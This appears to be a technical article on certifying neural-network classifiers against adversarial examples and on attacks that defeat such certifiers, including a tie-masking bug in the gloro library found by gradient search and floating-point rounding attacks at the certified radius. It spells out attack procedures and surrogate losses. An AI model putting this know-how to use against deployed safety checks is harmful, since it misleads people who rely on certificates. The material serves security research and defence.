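# Gradient-based attacks on robustness certifiers: how a search over inputs finds wrong or misleading certificates

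## What a robustness certificate claims and what an attack on it must find

A robustness certifier is a program that takes a classifier and an input and determines whether any small change to the input could alter the classifier's answer. If none could, the certifier issues a certificate, often with a radius, which is the distance around the input within which the predicted class stays the same. These guarantees matter most where a wrong label can cause harm, as in driving, medical imaging or malware detection. But certifiers are software that relies on mathematical assumptions, and researchers have attacked them with gradient descent on the input, a method they had long used against classifiers. Some of these attacks produce false certificates, while others produce true certificates for inputs that the classifier labels wrongly.

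### Adversarial examples and gradient search

People want certificates because of adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a model misclassifies them. Groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy described them independently around 2013. In a well-known case, faint noise added to a photograph of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, notes that such perturbations take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless they are large. Ordinary testing therefore tends to miss them.

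What counts as "slightly" depends on how distance is measured. The Euclidean or ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, while the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel. The attacker may move an input x anywhere within some distance ε of where it started.

Most of this literature gives the attacker white-box access, which *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), defines as full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters. Attacking a certifier also requires knowledge of the certifier. In *Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022), the attacker can submit any input to the certifier and see the certified radius. This access is generous but fair, because a certificate is supposed to hold against every perturbation, however the attacker found it.

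With such access, the usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the scores favour a wrong class. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step, for the ℓ∞ distance, as

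xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)) )

Here J is the loss for the correct label y, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel, α is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. The attacker repeats the step, usually from several random starting points, until the class changes or the attack reaches its step limit. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

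A failed PGD search is weaker evidence about a certifier than about a classifier. Mądry's group ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better, but allowed that isolated points with far higher loss might exist. A certifier's flaw can lie at such a point, and Jin and colleagues argue that plain PGD misses the failures that floating-point rounding causes.

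A certifier's yes-or-no answer is constant almost everywhere and jumps at a threshold, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. The attacker therefore has to minimise a surrogate loss, a differentiable quantity that falls as the input approaches the wanted outcome. This is often a margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competitor.

### What a certificate asserts

Write f(x) for the class that the model predicts at x. The model is robust at x within ε if

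for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

A certifier is sound if it certifies x at ε only when this statement is true, so it never gives a wrong guarantee. It is complete if it certifies x at ε whenever the statement is true, so it never misses a valid guarantee. A certifier can have either property without the other. For example, one that never certifies anything is sound, but it misses every valid guarantee.

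Jin and colleagues give matching definitions of soundness and completeness for certifiers that return a radius R. R is sound if every input within R of x gets the same class as x, and complete if every larger radius includes an input that gets a different class. A radius with both properties is the exact distance from x to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. For a two-class linear classifier that predicts from the sign of w·x + b, this distance is R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

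Neural networks have no such formula. For networks built from ReLUs (units that output max(0, z)), deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. Li and colleagues report the stronger result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would certify. Most practical certifiers are therefore sound but incomplete. When they fail to certify an input, the input may be fragile, or the analysis may have been too coarse.

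The definition of robustness does not involve the true label. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, and that a model can be confidently wrong at x and still have a valid certificate there. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" is robust at every input and every radius.

### The Lipschitz test

The cheapest certifiers use a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how much an output can change per unit of change in the input. Let mⱼ(x) be the margin between the predicted class and a competing class j, and let Lⱼ bound how fast that margin can change. Moving the input by at most ε then lowers the margin by at most Lⱼ · ε. The certifier checks, for every competing class j, that

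mⱼ(x) > Lⱼ · ε.

If every margin passes, no other class can overtake the predicted class within ε. Some versions use a single constant L for the whole vector of scores. In that case, Brau and colleagues certify a Euclidean distance equal to the smallest margin divided by (√2 · L).

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) derives the constants layer by layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix stretches distances by at most a factor of the matrix's operator norm, and a ReLU never stretches them. The product of the norms of all layers but the last therefore bounds the factor by which the distance between two inputs can grow before the final layer. Each class score is the dot product of one row of the final matrix with that layer's input, so multiplying the bound by the length of the difference between two rows gives the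 constant for the margin between those two classes.

For example, suppose a small network has two inputs and three classes, A, B and C. Its hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(0.5x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(0.25x₂), and its scores are 3h₁ for A, 4h₂ for B and 0 for C. The hidden layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 0.5. The output weight rows for A and B differ by (3, −4), which has length 5, so the constant for the A–B margin is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The rows for A and C differ by (3, 0), which has length 3, so the constant for the A–C margin is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. To be certified at ε = 0.3, an input with predicted class A needs a margin above 0.75 over B and above 0.45 over C.

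- The input (2, 2) has scores 3, 2 and 0. Its margins are 1 and 3, so it passes. The test would certify it at any radius below 1 / 2.5 = 0.4.
- The input (2, 2.4) has scores 3, 2.4 and 0. Its margin over B is only 0.6, so it fails.

Yet the model is robust at (2, 2.4) within 0.3. Near that point the A–B margin equals 1.5x₁ − x₂, which changes at a rate of at most about 1.80 rather than 2.5, so the boundary is 0.6 / 1.80 ≈ 0.33 away. The test is sound, but it is incomplete because it multiplies the worst case of one layer by the worst case of the next, though no single direction attains both.

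In deep networks this looseness compounds with every layer, and an ordinarily trained network may have almost no useful certificates. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) addresses this by building the test into training. It adds an output class for "not certifiably robust", which gets the highest score whenever another class's score could catch up with the predicted class's within ε. Since the added class is never the right answer, training pushes the network towards wide margins and small constants. The constants do not depend on the input, so the certifier computes them once, and each certificate then takes about as much computation as a prediction.

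### Bound propagation and branch and bound

A second family, usually called verifiers, analyses the network around the particular input. Verifiers take a model, an input and a radius, and return yes, no or unknown. The simplest ones replace each input value with an interval and compute, layer by layer, intervals that must contain every value the network can take. For the input (2, 2), where each coordinate can move by 0.3, the score of A lies between 2.55 and 3.45 and the score of B between 1.7 and 2.3. The lowest possible score for A is above the highest possible score for B, and C stays at 0, so the verifier returns yes.

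*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) states the general problem as finding the minimum of the margin over the allowed region. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on this minimum. If the bound is positive, the margin is positive everywhere in the region and the model is robust there. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive.

The slack comes mainly from ReLUs whose input can be either negative or positive within the region. Suppose a unit's input z ranges from −2 to 2. Its true output is max(0, z), but this bent line is hard to carry through later layers, so the verifier encloses it between straight lines. The upper line is z/2 + 1, so at z = 0 the bounds allow any value up to 1, although the true output is 0. CROWN passes such linear bounds backwards from the output to the input, a computation that modern GPUs do quickly.

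Branch and bound removes the slack piece by piece. The verifier picks one undecided unit and splits the region into a part where z ≥ 0 and a part where z < 0, so that the unit is exactly linear in each. It then bounds each part's margin again and keeps splitting wherever the bound is still negative. Once it has split every undecided unit, no approximation remains and the method is complete, but n undecided units can produce 2ⁿ parts. If the verifier stops early, it returns the lowest bound found so far, which is still sound. Published comparisons therefore often report the share of inputs on which the verifier ran out of time.

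### Randomized smoothing

Neither family copes easily with very large networks. Randomized smoothing does, because it treats the network as a black box and certifies a different classifier built from it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of x and returns the class that f assigns most often. They proved that if the top class wins at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, then g's prediction is constant within the Euclidean radius

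R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The proof asks which base classifier would lose votes fastest as x moves. The answer is a linear one whose boundary lies at right angles to the movement. After a shift of length d, its top class still holds a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), and this stays above one half exactly as long as d is less than R. With σ = 0.5, a share of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 0.99 gives 1.16.

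No one can compute the true vote share of a neural network exactly, so the certifier estimates it. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, it drew 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to count votes. It computed a lower confidence bound on the share from that count, used the bound as p, and abstained if p did not exceed one half. The experiments set the procedure's failure probability α to 0.001, so on any one run, the chance that it returns a radius within which g is not constant is at most one in a thousand.

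Changing the answer of f at a single point near x does not refute the certificate, because the guarantee concerns g. One wrong certificate among many thousands is also consistent with the theorem. To discredit a smoothing certifier, an attacker has to show that errors occur more often than α permits, or that the implementation departs from the theorem.

### False certificates and spoofed certificates

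To "fool" a certifier can mean two quite different things, and the searches run in nearly opposite directions.

A certificate is false if the certifier certifies an input x at ε but the model classifies some input x′ within ε of x differently. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) defines such a pair as a counterexample. The true label of x is irrelevant. Suppose a programming error made the certifier for the small network use 1 instead of 2.5 as the A–B constant. At ε = 0.5, it would certify the input (2, 2.4), because the margin of 0.6 exceeds 0.5. But the input (1.7, 2.6), which is only 0.36 away, scores 2.55 for A and 2.6 for B, so the classification changes from A to B. Anyone can check such a pair with two runs of the model, one run of the certifier and a measurement of distance. If the certifier is deterministic, one valid pair disproves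 its soundness.

How much a pair matters in practice depends on where x came from. If x is an unaltered test image and ε is a radius that people use, the failure affects ordinary operation. If the attacker also searched for x, then x may lie in a region that natural inputs never reach, or the certificate may fail only at a very small radius. The certifier is still unsound in that case, but the practical harm may be small.

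To spoof a certificate, an attacker needs only one manipulated input that the model labels wrongly and whose whole neighbourhood gets the same wrong label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein introduced the idea in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) and noted that the certificate remains technically correct. Suppose the small network receives an object of class B as the input (1.4, 2.4) and classifies it correctly, with scores of 2.1 for A and 2.4 for B. An attacker who moves the input to (2, 2) gets the label A, with a valid certificate for any radius below 0.4.

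The attacker had to move the input by 0.72 to do this, well beyond the certified radius. If the original lay within the certified radius of the altered input, a sound certificate would guarantee that both had the same label. A successful spoof therefore needs a change that is large by the certifier's measure of distance but hard for a person to notice, such as a smooth shift in brightness. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that an input which passes a sound check at prediction time cannot be an adversarial example. Their proof assumes that the attacker stays within ε, so it does not cover spoofing attacks, which move the input further.

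The surrogate loss depends on which kind of certificate the attacker wants. To find a false certificate, the attacker looks for a certified input near the decision boundary by reducing a margin towards zero. An attacker who wants a spoofed certificate instead moves the input deep into the wrong class, away from every boundary, so that the certifier returns a large radius.

### What the attacker may choose

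Studies also differ in how much the attacker controls. The weakest attacker chooses only the input. With white-box access, this attacker can inspect the model and the certifier but cannot change them. A false certificate found this way points to a defect in the certifier or in its assumptions about how the model computes.

A stronger attacker also chooses the weights, and so can design the network around the certifier's weak point. In the scenario Tobler and colleagues describe, the attacker posts a model online, advertises it as accurate and robust, and relies on the certifier to confirm the claim. A successful attack shows that nobody should trust the certificate for a model from an untrusted source, but it doesn't show how often certificates fail for models trained in good faith.

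Other attackers know or control the machine that runs the model. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network as a function of real numbers, from practical soundness, which concerns the program that actually runs. The two can differ because hardware and software determine the precision and order of the arithmetic. Their attacker uses knowledge of those details to build networks that behave differently in deployment than in the verifier's analysis, so in their experiments the attacker also controls the weights.

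### Certified and empirical robust accuracy

Most papers summarise robustness as a percentage of test inputs. Certified accuracy, also called verified robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the certifier certifies at ε. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried. The true robust accuracy, the share on which the model is both correct and robust, is usually out of reach. For a sound certifier,

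certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Both steps follow from counting inputs. If the certifier is sound, every correctly classified input that it certifies is also robust. Every correctly classified, robust input survives every attack that stays within ε. Mangal and colleagues prove that accuracy on data an attacker has already perturbed cannot fall below the certified accuracy on the original data, assuming also that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart.

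Suppose a certifier proves 60 of 100 test images robust, and PGD fails to break 75. The true number of robust images is from 60 to 75. The 15 images that survived PGD but were not certified may be robust inputs that the certifier was too coarse to certify, or fragile inputs that the attack failed to break, and the two percentages alone don't show which. Li and colleagues describe attacks and verification as approaching the same quantity from two sides. An attack that never missed an adversarial example would amount to a complete verifier.

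The comparison is valid only if both figures refer to the same model, test inputs, distance measure and radius. For randomized smoothing, both figures must be for the smoothed classifier g, and the lower one holds only with high probability. Spoofed certificates do not affect the comparison, because certified accuracy counts only unaltered inputs that the model labels correctly.

The inequality can also expose false certificates. If certified accuracy is higher than empirical robust accuracy on the same inputs, the attack broke at least one input that the certifier had certified. Finding that the inequality holds is much weaker evidence that the certificates are all correct, because a few false certificates can be outnumbered by robust inputs that the certifier failed to certify. A careful study therefore compares certificates and attacks input by input.

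## Code audit and gradient search: tied outputs that a certifier wrongly passes

Reading a certifier's source code can reveal a kind of input that it certifies by mistake, and gradient descent can then find such an input for a particular model. In the clearest case, Tobler and colleagues were writing a replacement for the certifier that Leino's group had released with its globally robust networks when they found an error in the original code. The error appears only when classes tie for the highest score. An attacker needs white-box access to exploit it but changes only the input.

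### Choosing a loss that leads to the error

Define the slack in the Lipschitz test as the amount by which the tightest margin passes:

s(x) = minⱼ ( mⱼ(x) − Lⱼ · ε ).

The certifier answers yes if s(x) is positive and no otherwise. For the small network from the previous section, with ε = 0.3, the inputs (2, 2.4) and (2, 2.3) both get the answer no, although the margin over B is 0.6 at the first and 0.7 at the second, which is closer to the threshold of 0.75. Because the answer is the same at both inputs, gradient descent can't use it to move toward the threshold.

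The slack itself has a useful gradient, and an attacker who raises the slack will usually reach an input that passes. But if the program computes the test correctly, every input with positive slack is robust, so this search finds only true certificates and cannot show that the certifier is wrong, though it can be used for a spoofing attack.

A certifier can issue a false certificate only where its code departs from the theorem behind it, or where the running model differs from the one the theorem describes. A code audit can show where these mismatches are. The attacker then needs a surrogate loss that decreases towards one of them and reaches its minimum there.

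### The extra score and the faulty mask

Leino's networks add one extra score to the scores of the ordinary classes. If the network gives class i the score yᵢ and predicts class j, the extra score should be

y⊥ = the maximum over all i ≠ j of ( yᵢ + ε · Lᵢⱼ ),

where Lᵢⱼ bounds how fast the margin between i and j can change. Each term shows how high class i could climb, relative to class j, if the input moved by ε. The certifier certifies the input when yⱼ is above y⊥.

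Leino and colleagues proved that this rule is sound. They showed that if an input passes, every other class i scores lower than j at all points within ε of that input. The proof relies on y⊥ being at least yᵢ + ε · Lᵢⱼ for each i, so the maximum has to include every class except j. They also point out that an input exactly on the decision boundary never passes, because some other class has the same score as j there, which makes y⊥ at least yⱼ.

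The program computes yᵢ + ε · Lᵢⱼ for every class, including the predicted class j. It must then remove the entry for j before taking the maximum, because the predicted class does not compete with itself. The usual way to do this is to mask the entry by overwriting it with minus infinity. Tobler and colleagues found that the code picks the entries to mask by value instead of by position, so it masks every class whose score equals the top score. This makes no difference unless several classes tie for the top score. In a tie, the code also masks the tied rivals, which are the ones most likely to overtake the predicted class.

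Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the error, because only an exact tie triggers it. For example, if L · ε is 2 for every pair of classes, scores of (5, 4.999, 0) give an extra score of 6.999, and the code correctly rejects the input. A search guided by the code's extra score would not find the error either, because the error does not affect that score until the tie is exact. Gradient descent would move away from the tie to widen the gap between the top score and the extra score.

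### A network with one input

Tobler and colleagues illustrate the error on a network that has one input, one hidden unit with weight 0.9, and two output scores with weights 1 and −1. For an input x, the scores are 0.9x and −0.9x. The network predicts the first class when x is positive and the second when x is negative. At x = 0 both scores are 0, and the usual rule for ties returns the first class.

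The margin between the two scores is 1.8x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.8. At x = 0 the correct extra score is 0 + 1.8ε. The top score, 0, is not above this for any ε, so a correct certifier rejects the input. The faulty code masks both scores because both equal the top score. This leaves only minus infinity in the list, which becomes the extra score. Since 0 is always greater than minus infinity, the code certifies x = 0 at every radius.

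This certificate is false at every positive radius. At x = −0.001, for example, the scores are −0.0009 and 0.0009, so the network predicts the second class.

The example works only if the hidden unit is linear. If it were a ReLU, every negative input would also produce (0, 0), and the rule for ties would return the first class for every input. The code would make the same mistake at x = 0, but the certificate would happen to be true.

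### Searching for an all-zero output

In a network with many inputs, an attacker has to search for a tie. Tobler and colleagues suggest looking for an input whose scores are all zero. They propose the mean absolute error between the output and the zero vector as the loss:

ℓ(x) = ( |N(x)₁| + … + |N(x)ₙ| ) / n,

where N(x)ᵢ is the score of class i. The loss is zero only when every score is zero. All the classes then tie, the code masks every entry, and it certifies the input at any ε.

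The attacker runs gradient descent on ℓ. Unlike in an ordinary PGD attack, the input doesn't have to stay close to an original image. The absolute error has a practical advantage over the squared error because its gradient with respect to a score stays the same size as the score approaches zero, while the squared error's gradient shrinks. The attacker may have to shorten the steps near the end to keep the scores from jumping back and forth across zero.

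We can run the search on the small network from the previous section, whose scores are 1.5x₁ for A, x₂ for B and 0 for C when both inputs are positive. At (2, 2) the scores are 3, 2 and 0, so the loss is 5/3 and its gradient is (1/2, 1/3). With a step size of 1, the search moves to (1.5, 1.67), then (1, 1.33), and after four steps to (0, 0.67). The score of A is now zero and adds nothing more to the loss. After two more steps, the search ends at (0, 0), where all three scores are zero. The faulty code certifies (0, 0) at any radius with the label A, though the network predicts B at (0, 0.1).

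The search has to make the scores exactly equal, because the code compares them as floating-point numbers. If one score is 0.0000001 and the others are 0, the mask works as intended and the code rejects the input. ReLUs make exact zeros easier to reach. If every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero, and the output layer has no bias terms (constants added to the weighted sums), then every score is exactly zero. This can hold throughout a region of inputs, so the search only has to find one input in that region.

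### Ties between two classes

The same error should affect inputs on which only the leading classes tie. This follows from the code as Tobler and colleagues describe it, but they report no experiment on partial ties. Suppose again that L · ε is 2 for every pair of classes, and that the scores are (5, 5, 0). The rule for ties returns the first class. A correct certifier computes the extra score as the larger of 5 + 2 and 0 + 2, which is 7, and rejects the input because 5 is less than 7. The faulty code masks both leading classes, so it computes the extra score as 0 + 2 = 2 and certifies the input because 5 is greater than 2.

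| Scores | Correct extra score | Extra score in the faulty code | Correct decision | Faulty code's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 0) | 4 | 4 | certify | certify |
| (5, 4.999, 0) | 6.999 | 6.999 | reject | reject |
| (5, 5, 0) | 7 | 2 | reject | certify |
| (0, 0, 0) | 2 | −∞ | reject | certify |

The input with scores (5, 5, 0) lies on the decision boundary between the first two classes. An arbitrarily small step will change the prediction, except in unusual cases where the two scores touch without crossing or stay tied throughout a region. In the small network, the input (2, 3) has scores of 3, 3 and 0, and the faulty code would certify it as A at ε = 0.3. Moving to (2, 3.01) raises the score of B to 3.01 and changes the prediction to B.

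A partial tie does not give a certificate at every radius. The remaining classes still have to pass the test, so the faulty code certifies the input only while ε is below

the minimum over the untied classes i of ( yⱼ − yᵢ ) / Lᵢⱼ.

At (2, 3) the only untied class is C, which has a margin of 3 and a constant of 1.5, so the code would certify any radius below 2, even though the true distance to the boundary is zero. Users can request larger radii than the one used in training. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's documentation for their *gloro* software library describes ε as a property that users can reset to certify a different radius.

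Partial ties are also much more common than all-zero outputs. To make ten scores zero, the attacker must satisfy ten equations at once, but a tie between two classes requires only one. Such ties exist, at least in exact arithmetic, for every network that has continuous scores and predicts at least two classes. On a straight line between two images with different predicted classes, the top class must change somewhere, and at that point the old and new top classes have equal scores. The attacker can find this point by repeatedly halving the line, or by gradient descent on the difference between the two scores.

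Floating-point arithmetic makes the last step less certain. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 5 are about 0.0000005 apart, and the two scores tie if they round to the same number. As the input crosses the boundary, the computed scores may jump past each other without being equal, and the attacker would then have to try another line. In a 16-bit format, the spacing near 5 is about 0.004, which makes exact ties far easier to find.

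A two-way tie could do more harm than an all-zero output, because the tied input can closely resemble a real image. Suppose the model correctly assigns an image to the second class, and the boundary with the first class is 0.2 away. If an attacker moves the image exactly onto the boundary, the two classes tie and the model returns the first. The faulty code may certify that answer at ε = 0.3, although the original image is only 0.2 away and has a different label. Mangal and colleagues proved that an input that passes a sound check cannot be an adversarial example, but this adversarial input would pass the faulty check. The attacker has little choice of label, however, because the model breaks ties by returning whichever tied class comes first in the list. Moving an image from the first class to its boundary with the second would therefore leave the label unchanged.

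### When the certificate is false

An all-zero output makes the certifier skip its test, but the certificate is false only if the model also classifies some input within ε differently. For networks without biases, the following argument partly settles whether such an input exists. It depends only on the network's structure and on the code as described, and Tobler and colleagues do not present it as an experimental result.

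A ReLU network without biases alternates between multiplying by a matrix and applying ReLUs. If all the inputs to either operation are multiplied by a positive number t, the outputs are multiplied by t too. For the whole network, therefore,

N(tx) = tN(x) for every t > 0.

Multiplying all the scores by t does not change their order, so tx gets the same class as x. If x is an image, tx with t below 1 is a dimmer version of it, so the network gives the image the same label at any brightness above zero.

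At the all-zero input, every score is zero. An attacker can dim any image until it is arbitrarily close to the all-zero input, without changing its class. For example, an image at a Euclidean distance of 10 from the all-zero input is 0.3 away when dimmed to 3% of its original brightness. Every ball around the all-zero input therefore contains inputs from every class that the network ever predicts. If the network predicts at least two classes, the faulty certificate for the all-zero input is false at every positive ε.

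This argument also means that an attacker can refute the certifier on a bias-free network without gradient descent. The attacker can submit the all-zero input, which is a black image in the usual pixel scale, and then a dimmed image from any class other than the one the tie-breaking rule returns.

An all-zero output at some other input x is harder to judge. If x lies inside a region where the last hidden layer is inactive, the scores stay zero for some distance in every direction and the tie rule returns the same class throughout, so the model is robust at x for small radii. In the small network, both hidden units are inactive when x₁ and x₂ are negative. At (−1, −1) all the scores are zero, and the tie rule returns A for every input within a distance of 1. The faulty code certifies (−1, −1) at every radius. These certificates are true up to a radius of 1 and false beyond it. For example,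 (−1, 0.1) is 1.1 away and gets the label B.

In a network without biases, such a certificate must fail once ε is greater than the distance from x to the all-zero input. The ball around x then contains a small ball around the all-zero input, which includes inputs of every class that the network predicts. So the claim that the code wrongly certifies an input "at any ε" is correct for all large enough radii, but the guarantee may still hold at a small radius.

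The attacker can use the same scaling property to turn one all-zero output into a false certificate at any chosen radius ε. If N(x) is zero, N(tx) is also zero, so the code also wrongly passes every dimmer version of x. Dimming x until its length is below ε puts the all-zero input inside the certified ball, which makes the certificate false. The drawback is that the images are nearly black when ε is small.

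To refute a certificate at the original x and at a radius smaller than the length of x, the attacker needs a second search, for a differently classified input within ε of x. Murray later searched for such inputs around the certified test images of Tobler's models, using PGD with 200 steps and five restarts per image. The search could also start from an input with an all-zero output, but it might not get far. The scores are constant inside an inactive region, so their gradients are zero and PGD cannot move unless a random start lands outside the region. It may work better to move from x towards known images of other classes and classify the points reached at a distance of ε.

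If the second search finds nothing, bound propagation can sometimes prove that the certificate is true despite the error that produced it. In a network without biases, it does this by showing that every unit in some hidden layer stays inactive throughout the ball around x, which means that all the scores are zero throughout the ball.

### Results on image classifiers

Tobler and colleagues confirmed on three image classifiers that the zero-output search finds inputs that the original code certifies at any ε. They had trained the classifiers with Leino's method, one each for MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The networks have 8 to 12 hidden ReLU layers, and their accuracies are 98.4%, 89.1% and 57.7%, respectively. The attack did not change any weights.

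The result shows that the error in the code affects trained networks of moderate size as well as the network with one input. Tobler and colleagues don't report the search's success rate, number of steps or number of starting points, so the result doesn't show how hard the attack is in general. They also don't say whether they kept the pixels within their valid range or whether the inputs they found resembled natural images.

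These omissions affect the attack's practical importance more than its logic, since the network with one input already proves the certifier unsound. But none of the three image classifiers has biases, so each outputs all zeros for a black image, and a search that only darkened its starting image would also succeed on them. A network with biases may have no input for which every score is zero, so success on these three models is weak evidence of how the search would do there. An attacker facing such a network could aim for any output with equal scores, for example by minimising the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Such an output may not exist either, though ties between two leading classes would.

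The error has probably had little effect on published robustness figures, because natural images rarely produce exact ties. Tobler and colleagues compared their replacement with the original code on the same three models. At each model's standard radius, the replacement certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images, 83.65% of the Fashion MNIST images and 46.12% of the CIFAR-10 images. The original code certified 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30 percentage points more, respectively.

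This comparison gives a rough upper limit on the number of natural ties. The replacement rejects all ties and uses upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants, while the original code approximates them from below, so the original should certify every image that the replacement certifies. On test sets of 10,000 images each, ties can explain at most 2 extra certificates on MNIST, 5 on Fashion MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10, and the different constants may well explain all of them. The error therefore puts at risk those who rely on the certifier to screen inputs that an attacker may have chosen.

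### Repairing the mask

To fix this, the program should mask by position, overwriting only the entry for the predicted class j, whatever the other scores are. For the scores (5, 5, 0), with L · ε equal to 2, the list then becomes (−∞, 7, 2), so the extra score is 7 and the program rejects the input. For an all-zero output, the extra score is ε times the largest relevant Lipschitz constant, which cannot be negative, so the program rejects that input too. Gradient descent on the mean absolute error would still find all-zero outputs, but they would no longer get certificates.

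Tobler and colleagues' replacement, whose code they proved correct with a program verifier, does not use a mask. It goes through the classes one at a time, skips only the position of the predicted class, and rejects the input if it finds a class i for which

Lᵢⱼ · ε ≥ yⱼ − yᵢ.

When i and j tie, the right-hand side is zero and the left-hand side cannot be negative, so the replacement always rejects the input, even at ε = 0, where a guarantee would be trivially true. At positive radii, the replacement removes no certificate that the Lipschitz test supports, because an input with zero margin can never pass that test. The replacement does not correct the certifier's separate error in computing Lipschitz constants, which an attacker can exploit by choosing the weights.

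Tobler and colleagues reported the masking error to the developers, and it is issue 9 in the gloro library's public issue tracker. It is unclear whether the developers have fixed it. Leino and colleagues' package page offers version 1.1.1 and includes no mention of a fix. The changelog in Safety CLI's *Gloro* also has 1.1.1 as the latest version and lists no change to the mask. The source repository may differ from the released package. OpenTrain, an index of research code, dates the repository's last update to 7 August 2025 but doesn't list the changes.

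To test their own copy without a gradient search, users can wrap a ReLU network without biases in the library's certifier, set ε to any positive value and submit the all-zero input. A repaired copy will return the extra class, meaning "not certifiably robust", while a copy with the masking error will return an ordinary class.

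## Searching inside the certified radius of unmodified models

Changing a few lines would fix the masking error, which was a mistake in one program. Rounding errors are harder to fix because most certifiers rely on proofs about real numbers but run on computers that can store only some of them. An attacker can exploit this without changing the model or finding a bug, by searching at the edge of the certified radius, where a tiny error can determine which class an input gets.

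### How rounding makes a certificate false

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant binary digits. The 64-bit format has 53 of these digits (roughly 16 decimal digits), the 32-bit format has 24 (roughly 7) and the 16-bit format has 11 (roughly 3). After each operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number that the format can hold. In the 32-bit format, rounding normally changes a result by at most 6 parts in 100 million.

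Suppose a computer that keeps only three significant digits runs the linear classifier that predicts from the sign of w·x + b, with w = (1, 1) and b = 0. For the input x = (2, 2), the formula from the first section, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, gives a radius of 4/√2 ≈ 2.8284, which the computer rounds up to 2.83. An attacker can then move the input 2.829 straight towards the boundary. This lowers each coordinate by about 2.0004, to −0.0004, so w·x becomes negative and the predicted class changes. The step is shorter than 2.83, so the certificate is false. The theorem behind the formula is still correct, but it guarantees only the unrounded radius.

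This program rounded only once. A real program rounds after every operation, so it would first store √2 as 1.41, then divide 4 by 1.41 and report 2.84. That radius would be too large by about 0.012 instead of 0.0016.

In this example, rounding affects the certifier's own calculation. It also affects the model, because the scores a network computes differ slightly from those the same weights would give in exact arithmetic. The running program's decision boundary therefore differs slightly from the one in the proof. Murray points out that a certifier has to allow for both effects, and that using exact arithmetic in the certifier does not account for rounding in the network.

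### The rounding search

Jin and colleagues designed a three-step attack that searches for inputs in the narrow gap between the true radius and the reported radius, R̃.

The attacker first finds the direction in which the boundary is nearest. For a linear classifier, the weights w give this direction. A ReLU network has no single w, but it is exactly linear around almost any input, because each hidden unit either passes its value on unchanged or outputs zero. The attacker sets the outgoing weights of the inactive units to zero and multiplies the layers' matrices together, which gives one row of weights per class. Subtracting the current class's row from the target class's row gives a direction ν, which is the gradient of the difference between the two scores.

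Next, the attacker scales the direction to the length of the certified radius:

δ = R̃ · ν / ‖ν‖.

In a network, a step this long may switch hidden units on or off, which makes ν out of date. The attacker therefore uses a form of PGD, taking many small steps, each 0.00001 long in the experiments, and recomputing ν after each one.

The input x + δ should now lie almost exactly on the boundary, where rounding can change its class. In the last step, the attacker tries perturbations that differ from δ only in their final digits. For each coordinate, the program lists the current value, the next two floating-point numbers above it and the next two below, and picks one of the five at random. In an example from Jin and colleagues, (0.9999999999999999, 1.0000000000000002) is a neighbour of (1.0, 1.0) in the 64-bit format. An image with 784 pixels has 5⁷⁸⁴ such combinations, so the attacker tests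 only a sample, typically a few thousand. The attack succeeds if one of these perturbations changes the class and has a norm of at most R̃.

On the three-digit computer, R̃ is 2.84 and the scaled perturbation is (−2.01, −2.01). The numbers next to 2.01 are 2.00 and 2.02, so one neighbouring perturbation is (−2.00, −2.01). It moves the input to (0, −0.01), where the class has changed. The true length of this perturbation is 2.8355, so it is within the certified radius.

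### Why gradients alone miss these inputs

In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, an image with pixel values from 0 to 255 had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925, and the successful perturbation had a computed length of 333.6087764918924. The difference, in the 13th decimal place, is close to the smallest that the 64-bit format can represent at this size. An ordinary PGD attack would almost never land in this gap because its steps are a sizeable fraction of the radius.

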